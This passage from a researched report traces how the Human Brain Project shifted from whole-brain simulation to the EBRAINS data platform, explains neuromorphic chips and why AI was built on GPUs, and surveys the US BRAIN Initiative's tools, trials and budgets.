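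On July 7, neuroscientists published an open letter to the Commission asking for an independent review of the project's science and management. It had more than 150 signatures at first and over 750 by September. The signatories also pledged not to apply for the partner projects. This pledge gave them leverage because about half of the planned budget and much of the data had to come through those projects. Frégnac and Laurent warned that a boycott could leave the planned databases empty.

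Defenders of the project pointed out that biologists had also criticized the Human Genome Project before it succeeded. Frégnac and Laurent answered that the genome project had a well-defined goal and mostly technological problems to solve. The Human Brain Project had no wiring map to guide its simulations and, in their view, no biological hypotheses for them to test. The same objection would apply to any plan to buy a technology by concentrating money on it. A large budget helps most when people already know which measurements or machines it should pay for, as they did for sequencing a genome in 1990 but not for simulating a human brain in 2013.

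That autumn the project's board of directors set up a mediation committee under Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research center in Germany, according to slides in *Human Brain Project Board Of funders 17 Septembre 2015* (2015) from FLAG-ERA, a network of national research funders. The committee had 27 members from inside and outside the project. On February 26, 2015, before the mediation committee had published its report, the board voted to disband the three-person executive committee, which was replaced by a larger board, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015).

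The mediators reported in March. Scientific American wrote that year that all but two of them agreed with the critics on almost every point. Grant reported in *Human Brain Project Reviewed* that a separate Commission review panel raised some of the same concerns.

### How simulation lost its place

The move away from simulation had begun before the open letter. The April 2014 plan limited most experimental work to human brain imaging and atlases, and Frégnac and Laurent complained that the project was turning into "an expensive database-management project". At that point, though, the databases were still meant mainly to supply data for a simulation.

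Dissolving the executive committee took control away from the people most committed to the simulation. Markram stopped attending the project's internal meetings in 2015 and sent a representative. The mediators then asked the project for concrete objectives it could reach in the time it had, which ruled out simulating a human brain at the cellular level by 2023. They also wanted its leaders to divide the simulation into smaller, better-defined parts, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015), and to bring cognitive neuroscience back into the core program. The project agreed, so a shrinking budget had to cover more fields.

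By January 2017 the new order of priorities was official. FLAG-ERA's *FLAG ERA JTC 2017 HBP* (2017) lists a European research infrastructure as the first objective, gathering and sharing data as the second, and "simulate the brain" as the third.

The project had opened its six platforms to users in 2016, but they worked largely separately. Markram had planned around one enormous computer. According to the Human Brain Project's final report, it quickly became clear that neuroscientists needed very large supercomputers less than they needed data storage and cloud services connected to them. Blue Brain had likewise run short of measurements before it ran short of computing power. In January 2018 the project received another €50 million, half of it from the EU, for interactive supercomputing and data storage. From 2020 it spent its last phase joining the platforms into a single service called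 EBRAINS.

*The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise*, an article that survives in a copy on Stephen Downes's website, concluded that the project had "effectively rebranded itself as a software project". The critics of 2014 had instead wanted experiments that tested ideas about how the brain works. They won the argument over Markram's leadership and got cognitive neuroscience restored to the project, but it still became mainly a provider of data and software, as they had feared.

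### What the project delivered

Members of the Human Brain Project built detailed models of particular brain regions but did not simulate a whole human brain. One model, of CA1, a part of the hippocampus important for memory, had about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. A human brain has about 17,000 times as many neurons.

The project's best-known scientific product is an atlas of the human brain. Researchers led by Katrin Amunts at Jülich used postmortem brains to make three-dimensional maps of more than 200 areas, most of them not described before. The maps show how each area's position and size vary from person to person. The atlas also connects these areas to the Allen Institute's data on gene activity, and researchers used the two together to link changes in gene activity in depression to changes in part of the frontal cortex. Other groups in the project produced atlases of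 rat and macaque brains. For brain emulation, the human atlas, which Amunts compares to Google Maps, would be useful as a guide to where things are. It shows areas and bundles of fibers but not which neuron connects to which, so it is not a connectome.

EBRAINS makes the atlas available along with data, models and simulation software. By September 2023 it had 8,475 returning users from 1,491 institutions. The project also gave neuroscientists much better access to supercomputers. When the project started, only a handful of neuroscience projects had time on them, but its computing network later provided time to more than a hundred.

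The future of the EBRAINS platform was uncertain when the flagship ended. In March 2023 the Commission turned down an application for €38 million to keep it running, then let the team apply again in June. The second application succeeded, and a follow-on project, EBRAINS 2.0, began in January 2024 with €38 million to last until 2026. The project is meant to complete the platform's transition into a sustainable infrastructure, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*. It costs about a fifth as much per year as the flagship did.

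The project also paid for two large neuromorphic machines, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, and supported work on implants for paralysis and blindness. Its most direct test of whether brain simulation can help patients is in epilepsy.

### The epilepsy trial

When drugs do not stop a person's seizures, surgeons can sometimes remove the brain tissue where the seizures start. That tissue is hard to find, and about 40% of these patients still have seizures after surgery. Viktor Jirsa and colleagues in Marseille developed a method called the Virtual Epileptic Patient to help locate the tissue.

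*Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy*, a 2026 review, describes how it works. The team first divides a scan of the patient's brain into regions and uses a second type of MRI scan to estimate how strongly each pair of regions is connected. They then model each region with a few equations that can switch between normal activity and a seizure. Finally, the software compares the model with recordings of the patient's seizures from electrodes inside the brain, and estimates how prone each region must be to start seizures for the model to match the recordings. This gives the surgeon a map of likely targets.

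The developers first tried this on past cases. In 53 patients, the model had a precision of 0.6, meaning that doctors had also identified 60% of the regions it marked as the source of seizures. The other 40% may be the model's mistakes or places the doctors missed. Given how often surgery fails, doctors must sometimes be wrong. Only the results of new operations can show which regions were mistakes and which were missed.

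The EPINOV trial, which began in June 2019, was designed to provide those results. It enrolled 356 people at 11 French hospitals and randomly assigned them to two groups. Surgical teams could consult the model for patients in one group but not for the other. Doctors and patients know who is in which group, which leaves some room for bias, but the trial is still a far stronger test than a comparison with old records.

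The trial has not yet shown whether the model helps. Jirsa presented first insights in December 2025, and a colleague described two cases. Judging by the model, removing less tissue could have been enough in one of them. According to EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, the evaluation phase was due to finish in late 2026, with the data analysis to follow. Even if the results are good, the company developing a commercial version will need further clinical studies before hospitals can use it.

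The epilepsy model, the Virtual Epileptic Patient, is also far from the simulation that Markram described. It represents a particular person, but uses a few equations for each brain region in place of many millions of neurons. Blue Brain's models had detailed neurons but did not represent any individual. An emulation would need to represent a particular person's brain in that detail, and nothing in the Human Brain Project did so at the scale of a whole brain.

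### What the evaluators and the critics were measuring

In September 2024 the Commission published *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), a very favorable review by five outside experts. They concluded that the project had transformed several areas of brain research and established a new "digital neuroscience". Their summary gives the project's specific objective as developing a shared computing infrastructure for neuroscience, and by that standard it clearly succeeded. They count more than 3,000 publications, 92 patent filings and 12 new companies. The project also beat its targets on nine of 15 performance indicators, especially those for the number of institutions using or contributing to EBRAINS.

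Frégnac, who remained a member of the project, judged it by whether it explained how the brain's levels, from molecules to behavior, fit together. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," he told Nature in 2023. Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist who left after signing the open letter, would have expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work but saw none. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who was never part of the project, thought it lacked a list of important, answerable questions.

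They disagree more about the project's purpose than about the facts. Pipa and colleagues acknowledge that the brain is still not fully understood and that work on linking its smallest parts to behavior is at an early stage, which is close to Frégnac's complaint. John Ngai, the director of the US government's BRAIN Initiative, called EBRAINS a valuable tool and argued that big science need not always aim at a moonshot, especially when nobody is sure of the steps. This is a reasonable defense of what the project became, but also an argument against having promised to simulate a human brain.

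Neither the number of users nor the lack of a breakthrough shows what would have happened without the project. One clue is that much of the research was already under way. The neuromorphic work had received a series of EU grants before 2013 and, according to the insider's account of its history, continued "almost intact" inside the flagship. Smaller grants would probably have kept it going, though with less money to build large machines. Blue Brain had its own Swiss funding and outlived the flagship. *Flagship Afterthoughts* (Frégnac, 2023) considers what the project could have done instead to produce better science.

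EBRAINS is a better candidate for something that would not have existed, at least at that size, without the Human Brain Project. Jirsa has said he could not have run the epilepsy trial without EBRAINS. He is now the platform's chief science officer, so he has a stake in the claim, but he also knows firsthand what the trial required.

### Did the Commission fail to get what it paid for?

There is good evidence that the human-brain simulation was mainly a way to win the competition. The Commission was choosing flagships partly for their vision and benefits to society, and partly for the size of the scientific community behind them. A simulated human brain provided the vision, and a shared infrastructure gave hundreds of laboratories a reason to sign up. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubts that the project would have been funded without "some kind of ridiculously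 ambitious goal attached to it". Frégnac and Laurent also admitted that they joined without believing all the promises.

Markram, though, was probably sincere about the goal. He had argued for it publicly since 2009, and the revolt happened because he tried to spend the money on something close to what he had promised. If he had seen the goal only as advertising, he would have had little reason to risk the coalition in 2014 by cutting research that did not serve the goal.

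The Commission had a different interest. It funded the flagships through a program meant to turn European science into a competitive advantage for industry, and the contract required platforms. The project delivered most of what the contract required, but not the virtual brain by 2020 that people had read about and been led to expect.

The project is a poor test of whether money can make brain simulation arrive sooner, because the full billion euros never arrived and much of what did went to atlases, medicine, robotics and computing services. A more determined funder would probably still have missed the target date. Markram's plan depended on having exascale computers, which perform a quintillion operations per second, by about 2020, and in 2023 the project was still waiting for Europe's first two. The lack of data on the brain's wiring would have been a bigger problem.

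The Human Brain Project tested a funder's control over the goal, and that control turned out to be weak. The Commission had promised only part of the money and relied on outside scientists to raise the rest. Those scientists had their own research to pursue, and when the leadership's plan stopped including it, they could threaten to withhold money and data. A funder who wants a particular technology to arrive first would face the same difficulty whenever the people able to build it care more about something else. Paying the whole cost would reduce their leverage without changing what they want to work on.

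### The aim returns at Stanford

On November 2, 2026, Stanford University announced a new attempt to build a digital twin of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), researchers plan to record about 14,000 hours of brain activity from roughly 100 people over five years. They will use the recordings to train a foundation model, a large AI model that people can adapt to many tasks. The main donors are the venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife, Mary Stevens, and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai also contributed. Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

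Like the Human Brain Project, the Stanford project promises a better understanding of the brain and, later, better treatment of its disorders, but its method is almost the reverse. Markram wanted to assemble a brain from its parts and see whether realistic activity emerged, while the Stanford team will start from the activity and train a network to predict it.

In the first of ten planned rounds of experiments, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. The team will record them in separate sessions with two kinds of scanner. One is a very strong MRI machine, which tracks blood oxygen and can locate activity to within about a millimeter. The other uses wearable magnetic sensors, which follow activity from one millisecond to the next but locate it less precisely. According to Wu Tsai Neurosciences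 Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the team will test the trained model on conditions it has not seen, on other groups' data and against simpler models. The Human Brain Project never had standards this clear for its simulation of the whole brain.

The most ambitious part is the institute's "super-resolution hypothesis" that a model forced to match both kinds of recording, as well as people's behavior, will reveal activity in finer detail than either scanner can measure, rivaling electrodes inside the brain. This may work for some patterns, because each scanner detects activity that the other misses. But a cubic millimeter of human cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, and many arrangements of their activity could produce the same overall signal. Researchers would need to compare the model's results with recordings from inside the brain to find out whether it had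 reproduced the right arrangement.

In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, a successful Stanford model would simulate the brain without emulating it, because its internal rules could be completely different from the brain's own. It could still be very useful to doctors and neuroscientists, but someone who wants to copy a person would learn nothing from it about the brain's wiring or rules of plasticity.

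The Stanford plan also depends on methods that hardly existed when the Human Brain Project began. In 2012 Markram expected a simulated brain to show engineers how to build more capable computers. AI developed without one, and the Stanford team is now using AI to try to model the brain.

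## Computer chips modelled on the brain, and why AI was built on other hardware

Engineers have designed neuromorphic hardware without a finished brain simulation to learn from. Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology was designing circuits that imitate neurons in the 1980s, and since 2005 the US Department of Defense and the European Union have paid for several large machines of this kind. If public money was going to produce the early neuromorphic AI that Bostrom feared, these programs were an obvious place to expect it.

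### How a spiking chip works

An ordinary computer stores data in its memory and does calculations in a separate processor. Moving data between the two can take more time and energy than the calculations themselves, a problem computer scientists call the von Neumann bottleneck. The brain avoids this problem because the same tissue does both jobs, as Modha (2008) pointed out in *IBM Awarded DARPA funding via SyNAPSE Program*. Dharmendra Modha led IBM's work on brain-inspired chips from 2004 to 2026.

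A typical spiking chip copies the brain's arrangement, with many small cores that each hold their own model neurons and the strengths of their synapses. Each neuron keeps a running total that represents its voltage. When a spike arrives, the core adds the strength of each synapse it reaches to the receiving neuron's total. When a neuron's total passes a threshold, the neuron sends out its own spike and resets. Between spikes, the circuits do very little and use little power.

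In most AI systems, a neuron's output is a number instead of a spike. To get the outputs of a layer of neurons, the computer multiplies a matrix of connection strengths by a list of inputs. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of small arithmetic units that do these multiplications at the same time. It normally does all of them, even where an input is zero and the product adds nothing to the output.

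Suppose each of 256 inputs connects to all of 256 neurons, which is the size of one core in IBM's TrueNorth chip. For each new set of inputs, a GPU does 65,536 multiplications, one per connection, and about as many additions. If only five inputs spike at a given moment, a spiking core does 5 × 256 = 1,280 additions and no multiplications.

That is about a fiftieth as many steps, but a single spike carries much less information than a number. To represent 0.37, an input may have to spike at a certain rate for a while. If that takes 50 time steps, the spiking core does 64,000 additions and loses most of its advantage. A GPU can also fetch each connection strength once and apply it to hundreds of inputs, so it moves less data per input. Spiking hardware therefore does best when signals are rare and arrive one at a time, as they do from a microphone in a quiet room.

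### SyNAPSE and the cat

In April 2008 DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, invited proposals for its Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics (SyNAPSE) program. According to the extracts in Modha's *SyNAPSE* (2008), DARPA wanted to "break the programmable machine paradigm" and develop electronics that could eventually scale to the size of a brain. It said that programmable machines were a million to a billion times less efficient than biological systems in complex, real-world environments, and that they depended on algorithms written by people, while brains learn for themselves which features of their surroundings matter.

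IBM later produced a figure within DARPA's range. Its researchers ran a human-scale simulation, with 100 trillion synapses, 1,500 times slower than real time. A computer fast enough to run it in real time would have needed 12 gigawatts, or 600 million times the brain's 20 watts. But that is the power needed to imitate a brain on an ordinary computer, and an AI system can do useful work without imitating one.

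Three teams, led by IBM, Hewlett-Packard and HRL Laboratories, competed in the program. DARPA had paid about $53 million toward IBM's project by August 2014, according to IBM.

IBM began with supercomputer simulations, which its engineers used to help design the chip. The simulation it announced in November 2009 had 1.6 billion neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses, comparable in scale to a cat's cortex. Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, explained that the wiring followed statistics from studies of cat cortex and that the synapses could change with use. Activity spread through the model in patterns resembling those in real brains. The simulation used 147,456 processors and took at least 83 seconds to reproduce one second of activity. It won the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for supercomputing.

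Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, Bernard Meyerson, calling the announcement a "scam" and a "hoax", as eWeek reported in *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*. Futurismic's *IBM cat-brain sim actually a scam?* (2009) reproduced his technical complaint that IBM's neurons were single points with no branches or detailed ion channels, unlike the neurons in Blue Brain's models.

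Markram was right that the number of neurons in a model is a poor measure of how closely it resembles a cat's brain. IBM invited the confusion by calling its paper "The Cat is Out of the Bag". But Modha had not claimed to have built a cat's brain, and he pointed out in his announcement that the simulated cat did not chase the simulated rat. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) explained that Markram was trying to understand how brains work, while Modha was trying to design electronics. Simple neurons were good enough for Modha's purpose because the neurons on the chip would also be simple.

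IBM forecast that a human-scale simulation might run in nearly real time by 2019, and Markram had promised his by the same year.

### What TrueNorth could and could not do

IBM unveiled the TrueNorth chip in August 2014. It had a million neurons, as DARPA required, and 256 million synapses in 4,096 cores, four times as many cores as IBM had committed to. It used only 70 milliwatts, according to *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* (Modha, 2014). DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) reported that it used a hundredth as much power for complex processing as the best existing chips. TrueNorth could do 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt, or about 22 trillionths of a joule per operation.

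The chip still had far fewer synapses than IBM had originally envisaged. In 2009 the company had compared its cat-scale simulation to a thousand future chips, each with a million neurons and 10 billion synapses. TrueNorth had a million neurons but only 256 synapses per neuron, about a fortieth of the number in that comparison. Rat and mouse brains have roughly 10,000 per neuron.

TrueNorth also could not learn, although DARPA had asked for a machine that would learn about its surroundings by itself. The words "adaptive" and "plastic" are in SyNAPSE's name, and according to DARPA, researchers in the program's first phase made nanometer-scale electronic synapses that could change their strength. But TrueNorth used conventional silicon, and Modha described on-chip learning as something for a later generation. Users had to train a network on another computer and then load the finished connection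 strengths onto the chip, which ran the network very efficiently.

Modha hoped to put 4,096 TrueNorth chips in one rack, with 4 billion neurons. The largest system in Modha (2019), in *IEEE Computer Cover Feature*, had 64 chips. The US Air Force had a TrueNorth supercomputer called Blue Raven, but was still investigating what to use it for when DatacenterDynamics reported on it. By 2019 TrueNorth had over 200 partners at more than 50 institutions, mostly universities, government laboratories and corporate research centers (EDACafe, 2019), which is a respectable number for a research tool but far from a mass market.

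IBM's next chip, NorthPole, came out in 2023. It kept the memory close to the arithmetic but dropped the spikes, and it runs conventional neural networks, including language models. "We are driven not so much by neuroscience," Modha said in a 2025 interview that he reproduces on his website. A rack of 288 NorthPole cards can do 115 quadrillion low-precision operations per second on 30 kilowatts, or about 3.8 trillion per watt, roughly 80 times TrueNorth's figure. The comparison is loose, because the operations differ and NorthPole benefits from newer manufacturing, but it helps explain why the team saw little reason to return to spikes.

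Modha's *About Me* puts the total funding for IBM's brain-inspired chips since 2008 at more than $225 million, mostly from the US military. Modha left IBM in July 2026 and started a company the next month.

### SpiNNaker, BrainScaleS and Loihi

The Human Brain Project supported two machines with almost opposite designs. SpiNNaker, which Steve Furber's group developed at the University of Manchester, has just over a million simple processor cores of a kind common in mobile devices. Each core runs software that simulates many neurons. An unusual network connects the cores and carries enormous numbers of tiny messages, each representing one spike. Researchers can switch to a different kind of neuron by changing the software, and the machine can run in real time, so it can control a robot. But simulating neurons in software uses more energy than building them directly into circuits.

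BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, has physical circuits whose voltages follow roughly the same equations as those of real neurons. In FACETS, the EU project that began this work in 2005, researchers planned to fit 200,000 neurons and 50 million synapses on one silicon wafer, and their prototypes ran 100,000 times faster than real neurons. At that speed, a day of brain activity takes less than a second, which makes it practical to study slow processes such as learning. However, no two analog circuits behave in exactly the same way, so researchers have to calibrate them. Researchers also cannot easily switch the circuits to a different type of neuron.

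Both designs existed before the Human Brain Project, which paid to enlarge the machines, open them to outside scientists over the internet, and develop a second generation of each. Pipa and colleagues count neuromorphic computing among the project's notable achievements.

BrainScaleS-2 is a smaller chip that researchers can use through EBRAINS. It has the plasticity that TrueNorth lacked, because processors next to its synapses can change the synapses' strengths while a network is running. Engineers in Dresden and Manchester developed SpiNNaker2, which has become a commercial product. *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026) reports that a system with 656,640 cores is now installed at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre.

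Intel has developed spiking chips called Loihi since 2017. They can also change their synapses as they run. In 2019 Intel had a 64-chip system with 8 million neurons and planned to reach 100 million by 2020, which it did. Its Hala Point system of 2024 has 1.15 billion neurons, although a Chinese machine has since passed it. Intel has offered Loihi mainly to researchers.

### Why deep learning settled on GPUs

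AI was built on GPUs, which chipmakers had developed for video games and film graphics. Graphics require the same simple arithmetic for millions of points at once. Training a neural network requires similar computation, and researchers began using GPUs for it in the 2000s. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) reports that in 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two such cores and four GPUs.

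University laboratories could buy GPUs cheaply because gamers had already paid for most of the development. Specialized chips for neural networks had existed since the 1980s, but Hooker says they never had enough users to survive. DARPA had already seen a similar failure with Thinking Machines, which built a highly parallel computer in the 1980s and went bankrupt after its initial DARPA funding ran out. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new generation of chip at $30–80 million, so DARPA's six years of payments to IBM would have covered about one. GPU companies could pay for a new generation every few years out of their sales.

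GPUs also had better software. Researchers could reuse familiar programming languages and share libraries such as Torch, which appeared in 2002. Modha wrote that translating ordinary C++ code for TrueNorth was "like using a hammer for a screw", and IBM had to create a simulator, a programming language and a teaching curriculum for the chip.

A more basic obstacle was the way deep learning systems learn. Training repeatedly adjusts each connection strength w by a rule called gradient descent:

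w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the network's error, η is a small step size, and ∂L/∂w is how much the error would change if w changed slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates this by working backward from the error through every neuron between it and w. Backpropagation needs each neuron's output to change a little when its input changes a little.

A spiking neuron does not behave like that. Its output s depends on its voltage v and its threshold θ:

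s = 1 if v ≥ θ, and s = 0 otherwise

A small change in v usually has no effect on s, so the slope ds/dv is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies such slopes together, so a single zero makes the whole product zero and leaves no information about how to improve the earlier connections. Researchers can get around this by treating the threshold as a smooth slope during training, or by training a conventional network and then converting it into a spiking one. Both methods work, but researchers mostly do the training on GPUs and use the spiking chip only afterwards.

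Brains probably learn by more local rules. Markram helped discover one of them, in which a synapse grows stronger if its spike arrives just before the receiving neuron fires. Such rules suit spiking chips because all the information they need is already at the synapse. But Hooker notes that scientists still don't understand how the brain turns these local changes into useful learning across the whole network, and nobody has shown that local rules can train large networks as well as gradient descent does.

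### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Most of deep learning's main algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but it lost this lottery for decades because processors were bad at multiplying large matrices. It began to succeed when GPUs became powerful enough, and its success then gave chipmakers a reason to design even better hardware for it.

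This makes it harder for other ideas to compete. One of Hooker's examples is capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that hardware designed for transformers, the networks behind most language models, could lead generative AI researchers to neglect approaches that might be better in the long run, such as generating text by diffusion.

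*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can influence hardware too, and advises them to develop algorithms for new platforms before the platforms become widely available. IBM did this for its TrueNorth chip. Its simulator matched the chip spike for spike, so the team could start writing applications long before the factory delivered any chips. The early start helped the team but did not attract many users.

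The wrong hardware must be part of the reason spiking networks failed, though it may not be the only reason. No spiking chip has had anything like the investment that went into GPUs, and nobody has built a spiking machine for training networks on the same scale. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

But researchers can simulate spiking networks on ordinary computers, even if they run slowly. If spikes made networks much better at learning, researchers should have seen this in small simulations, just as small conventional networks could already recognize handwritten digits in 1989, long before GPUs made large ones practical. Advocates of spiking chips usually argue that they save energy, not that they make AI more capable. And IBM dropped spikes when it had both the chip and the software. The lack of a good training method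 therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the lack of hardware.

The hardware lottery explains the timing of deep learning better than it explains the failure of spiking networks. If GPUs had come ten years later, deep learning would probably have been delayed too. GPUs have affected AI more than any other hardware, but they were developed for people who played computer games and were not thinking about AI. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to influence which technology arrives first.

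### Spiking chips on the market

Spiking chips have started to find commercial uses, mainly in small devices that have to listen or watch all the time. *Innatera opens Pulsar to sensor developers* (Peddie, 2026) reports that engineers can now buy evaluation hardware for Innatera's Pulsar chip from the distributor DigiKey. They can use it to detect whether someone is in a room, recognize spoken keywords or monitor industrial equipment. Pulsar also contains a conventional neural-network accelerator and an ordinary controller, so customers do not have to use spikes for every task.

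BrainChip (2026) has launched a card that lets developers try its Akida technology in a desktop computer. The company has also released software that can send lightweight tasks to Akida processors instead of GPUs in data centers (Lagonsin, 2026, *BrainChip links Akida processors with IBM Symphony*). Evaluation kits like the card are for engineers who are still deciding whether to use a chip, so they are weak evidence of demand.

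The strongest commercial evidence comes from the Dresden company behind SpiNNaker2. It has raised $90 million, made more than 70,000 chips and signed up more than 30 customers, according to *Dresden AI chipmaker Sparxity closes Series A, taking funding to $90M* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its revenue quadrupled between 2024 and 2025. In October 2026, however, it changed its name from SpiNNcloud to Sparxity to reflect a new focus on sparsity. Many AI models now use only a small part of their network for each task, and the company is designing chips that skip the rest. It hopes to run very sparse models up to 44 times faster.

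Sparxity and IBM both kept some of the brain's ways of saving energy, and both now sell or develop hardware for running AI that other people trained by conventional methods. This is a spillover from neuromorphic research into AI, but so far it has only made existing AI cheaper to run, and it came after GPUs had made that AI possible.

The public programs largely delivered the hardware they had planned. IBM delivered its million-neuron chip, TrueNorth, six years after winning the contract for DARPA's SyNAPSE program, and the Human Brain Project opened its neuromorphic machines to users in 2016, less than three years after it began. But the brain-like design was also supposed to produce intelligence, and it never did. In 2012, while IBM was still working on TrueNorth, deep networks trained on GPUs made their breakthrough in image recognition. They learned which features of an image mattered,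 as DARPA had wanted, but ran on the programmable machines that SyNAPSE was meant to replace.

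## National brain programs in the United States, Japan and China

SyNAPSE and the Human Brain Project both funded machines that imitate a brain at a time when neuroscientists could measure very little of what a brain does. The main American brain program, the BRAIN Initiative (Brain Research Through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies), started with measurement. President Obama announced it in April 2013, about two months after the European Commission chose Markram's proposal. Japan followed in 2014 with a program built around studying a small monkey, and China in 2021 with one that pairs brain research with AI.

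### Why the United States paid for tools

The initiative grew out of a 2012 proposal by Rafael Yuste, George Church and four other scientists to record every spike from every neuron in a brain circuit. No instrument could come close to that. Electrodes could follow at most a few hundred neurons, and an MRI scanner showed the whole brain but averaged over many thousands of cells at each point. Most circuits that interest neuroscientists fall between those two scales.

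The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, asked 15 scientists to turn the idea into a plan. Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University and William Newsome of Stanford led the group, which published *BRAIN 2025* in June 2014. It recommended raising spending to $400 million a year during the first six years and $500 million a year during the next six. Grens reported in *BRAIN Initiative Asks for $4.5B* that the total was $4.5 billion. At the time, NIH had put in $40 million and Obama had asked Congress for $100 million.

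The plan had seven goals, now listed in the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Priority Areas*. Researchers were to take a census of the brain's cell types, map its wiring at several scales, record from far more neurons at once, learn to switch chosen neurons on and off, develop theories and methods of data analysis, and study the brains of human volunteers. The seventh goal was to combine all of this to explain how brain activity produces thought and behavior. Simulating a brain was not a goal, though the plan included models under theory, as one way to make sense of data.

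Bargmann and Newsome's group wanted to spend the early years mainly building instruments and the later ones using them. Scientists who disagree about how the brain works can all use a better probe, so the program didn't need them to agree. Disagreement of that kind nearly broke up the Human Brain Project in 2014. The group also expected to get some things wrong and asked for a later review because neuroscience develops unpredictably, and a second working group reported in 2019 (NIH BRAIN Initiative, 2019).

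### What the tools delivered

The cell census is the clearest success. Researchers separate brain tissue into single cells or nuclei, measure which genes are active in each one, and use software to group those with similar patterns. They also measure gene activity in intact slices to find where each type of cell sits. In 2023, teams in the initiative's census network published an atlas of the whole mouse brain with about 5,300 cell types, and a first draft of a human brain atlas with more than 3,000. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review reports that researchers can now map over 100 million cells in a single study, and attributes this partly to BRAIN funding and partly to the falling price of gene sequencing.

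Medical researchers already use the results. One team used tools from the census to find that Alzheimer's disease seems to damage the brain in two phases, the first of which kills only a few vulnerable cell types before any memory problems appear. The atlases are a smaller step toward emulation. A neuron's active genes suggest which ion channels it has, but not how many are on each branch or how strong its synapses are. Blue Brain had to estimate those numbers.

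Recording has improved as well, but the initiative deserves less of the credit. The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) reports that denser recordings are among the recent advances that excite neuroscientists most. The best-known new probe is Neuropixels, a silicon needle thinner than a hair, released in 2017. It has 960 recording sites, and researchers can read 384 of them at once. Private funders paid for the first version: the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Allen Institute and two British charities, Wellcome and Gatsby. NIH helped pay for the second, which has 5,120 sites on four needles.

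Researchers usually have to get new genes into particular neurons to switch them on and off. A team with BRAIN support engineered a virus that crosses from the blood into a mouse's brain by attaching to a human protein. If it works in people, it could deliver gene therapy without surgery. The initiative also helped pay for wiring maps of fly, mouse and human tissue and for implants that turn brain activity into speech.

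### An adaptive implant for Parkinson's disease

Many people with Parkinson's disease have an electrode deep in the brain that sends out a constant stream of pulses. The stimulation they need varies during the day as the effect of their medicine rises and falls. A setting that is strong enough when the drug wears off may cause involuntary movements when the drug's effect peaks. Adaptive stimulation is meant to solve this by measuring the patient's brain activity and adjusting the pulses as it changes.

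Carina Oehrn, Philip Starr and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco tested the idea in a trial published in 2024. They recruited four men whose symptoms still fluctuated. For each patient, they looked for a brain signal that showed whether the medicine was working, and the best one was a fast rhythm that had synchronized to the stimulation. When the signal crossed a threshold, the implant raised or lowered the current. Each man received both the adaptive program and his best conventional setting, in random order and without knowing which was running. The patients' most troublesome symptoms improved by about 50% with the adaptive program, according to the BRAIN Initiative Alliance, a group of the initiative's public and private partners.

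Comparing each patient with himself makes a very small trial more informative, since differences between patients can't explain the result. But four people are too few to show how often the treatment works or what its rarer side effects are, and the researchers presented the trial as a feasibility study. The idea also didn't start with the initiative, since researchers in Oxford had tried adaptive stimulation in patients by 2013. Medtronic, which made the implants for the San Francisco trial, won US approval for its own adaptive system in February 2025. BRAIN grants probably improved the treatment and made it available somewhat earlier, but patients would have received some version of it anyway.

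Others are trying the same approach in other parts of the brain. *From Discovery to Hope* (Montojo, 2026) describes a small pilot in which implants detected activity linked to fear and traumatic memories in people with severe post-traumatic stress disorder and responded with a pulse.

The last of the seven goals, explaining how the brain's activity produces thought, is the furthest from completion. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review still describes work to understand the human brain as in its early stages. Frégnac made almost the same complaint about the Human Brain Project, but the American program had not promised a finished brain by a particular date.

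### A budget that Congress did not hold steady

NIH spent about $1.3 billion on more than 700 awards through 2019, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Goals of ACD BRAIN Initiative Working Group 2.0 and Neuroethics Subgroup*. Spending then grew quickly until 2023 and fell even faster afterward because of the way Congress funds the program.

Part of the BRAIN Initiative's budget, known as the base, goes through ten NIH institutes, and Congress sets it every year. The rest came from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that fixed a different payment for each year from 2017 to 2026. The 2023 payment was unusually large, at $450 million, so Congress cut the base by $238 million, and the total still rose. The next payment was only $172 million, and Congress did not restore the base.

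| Fiscal year | Base ($ million) | Cures Act ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |
| 2027, if the base stays the same | 234 | 0 | 234 |

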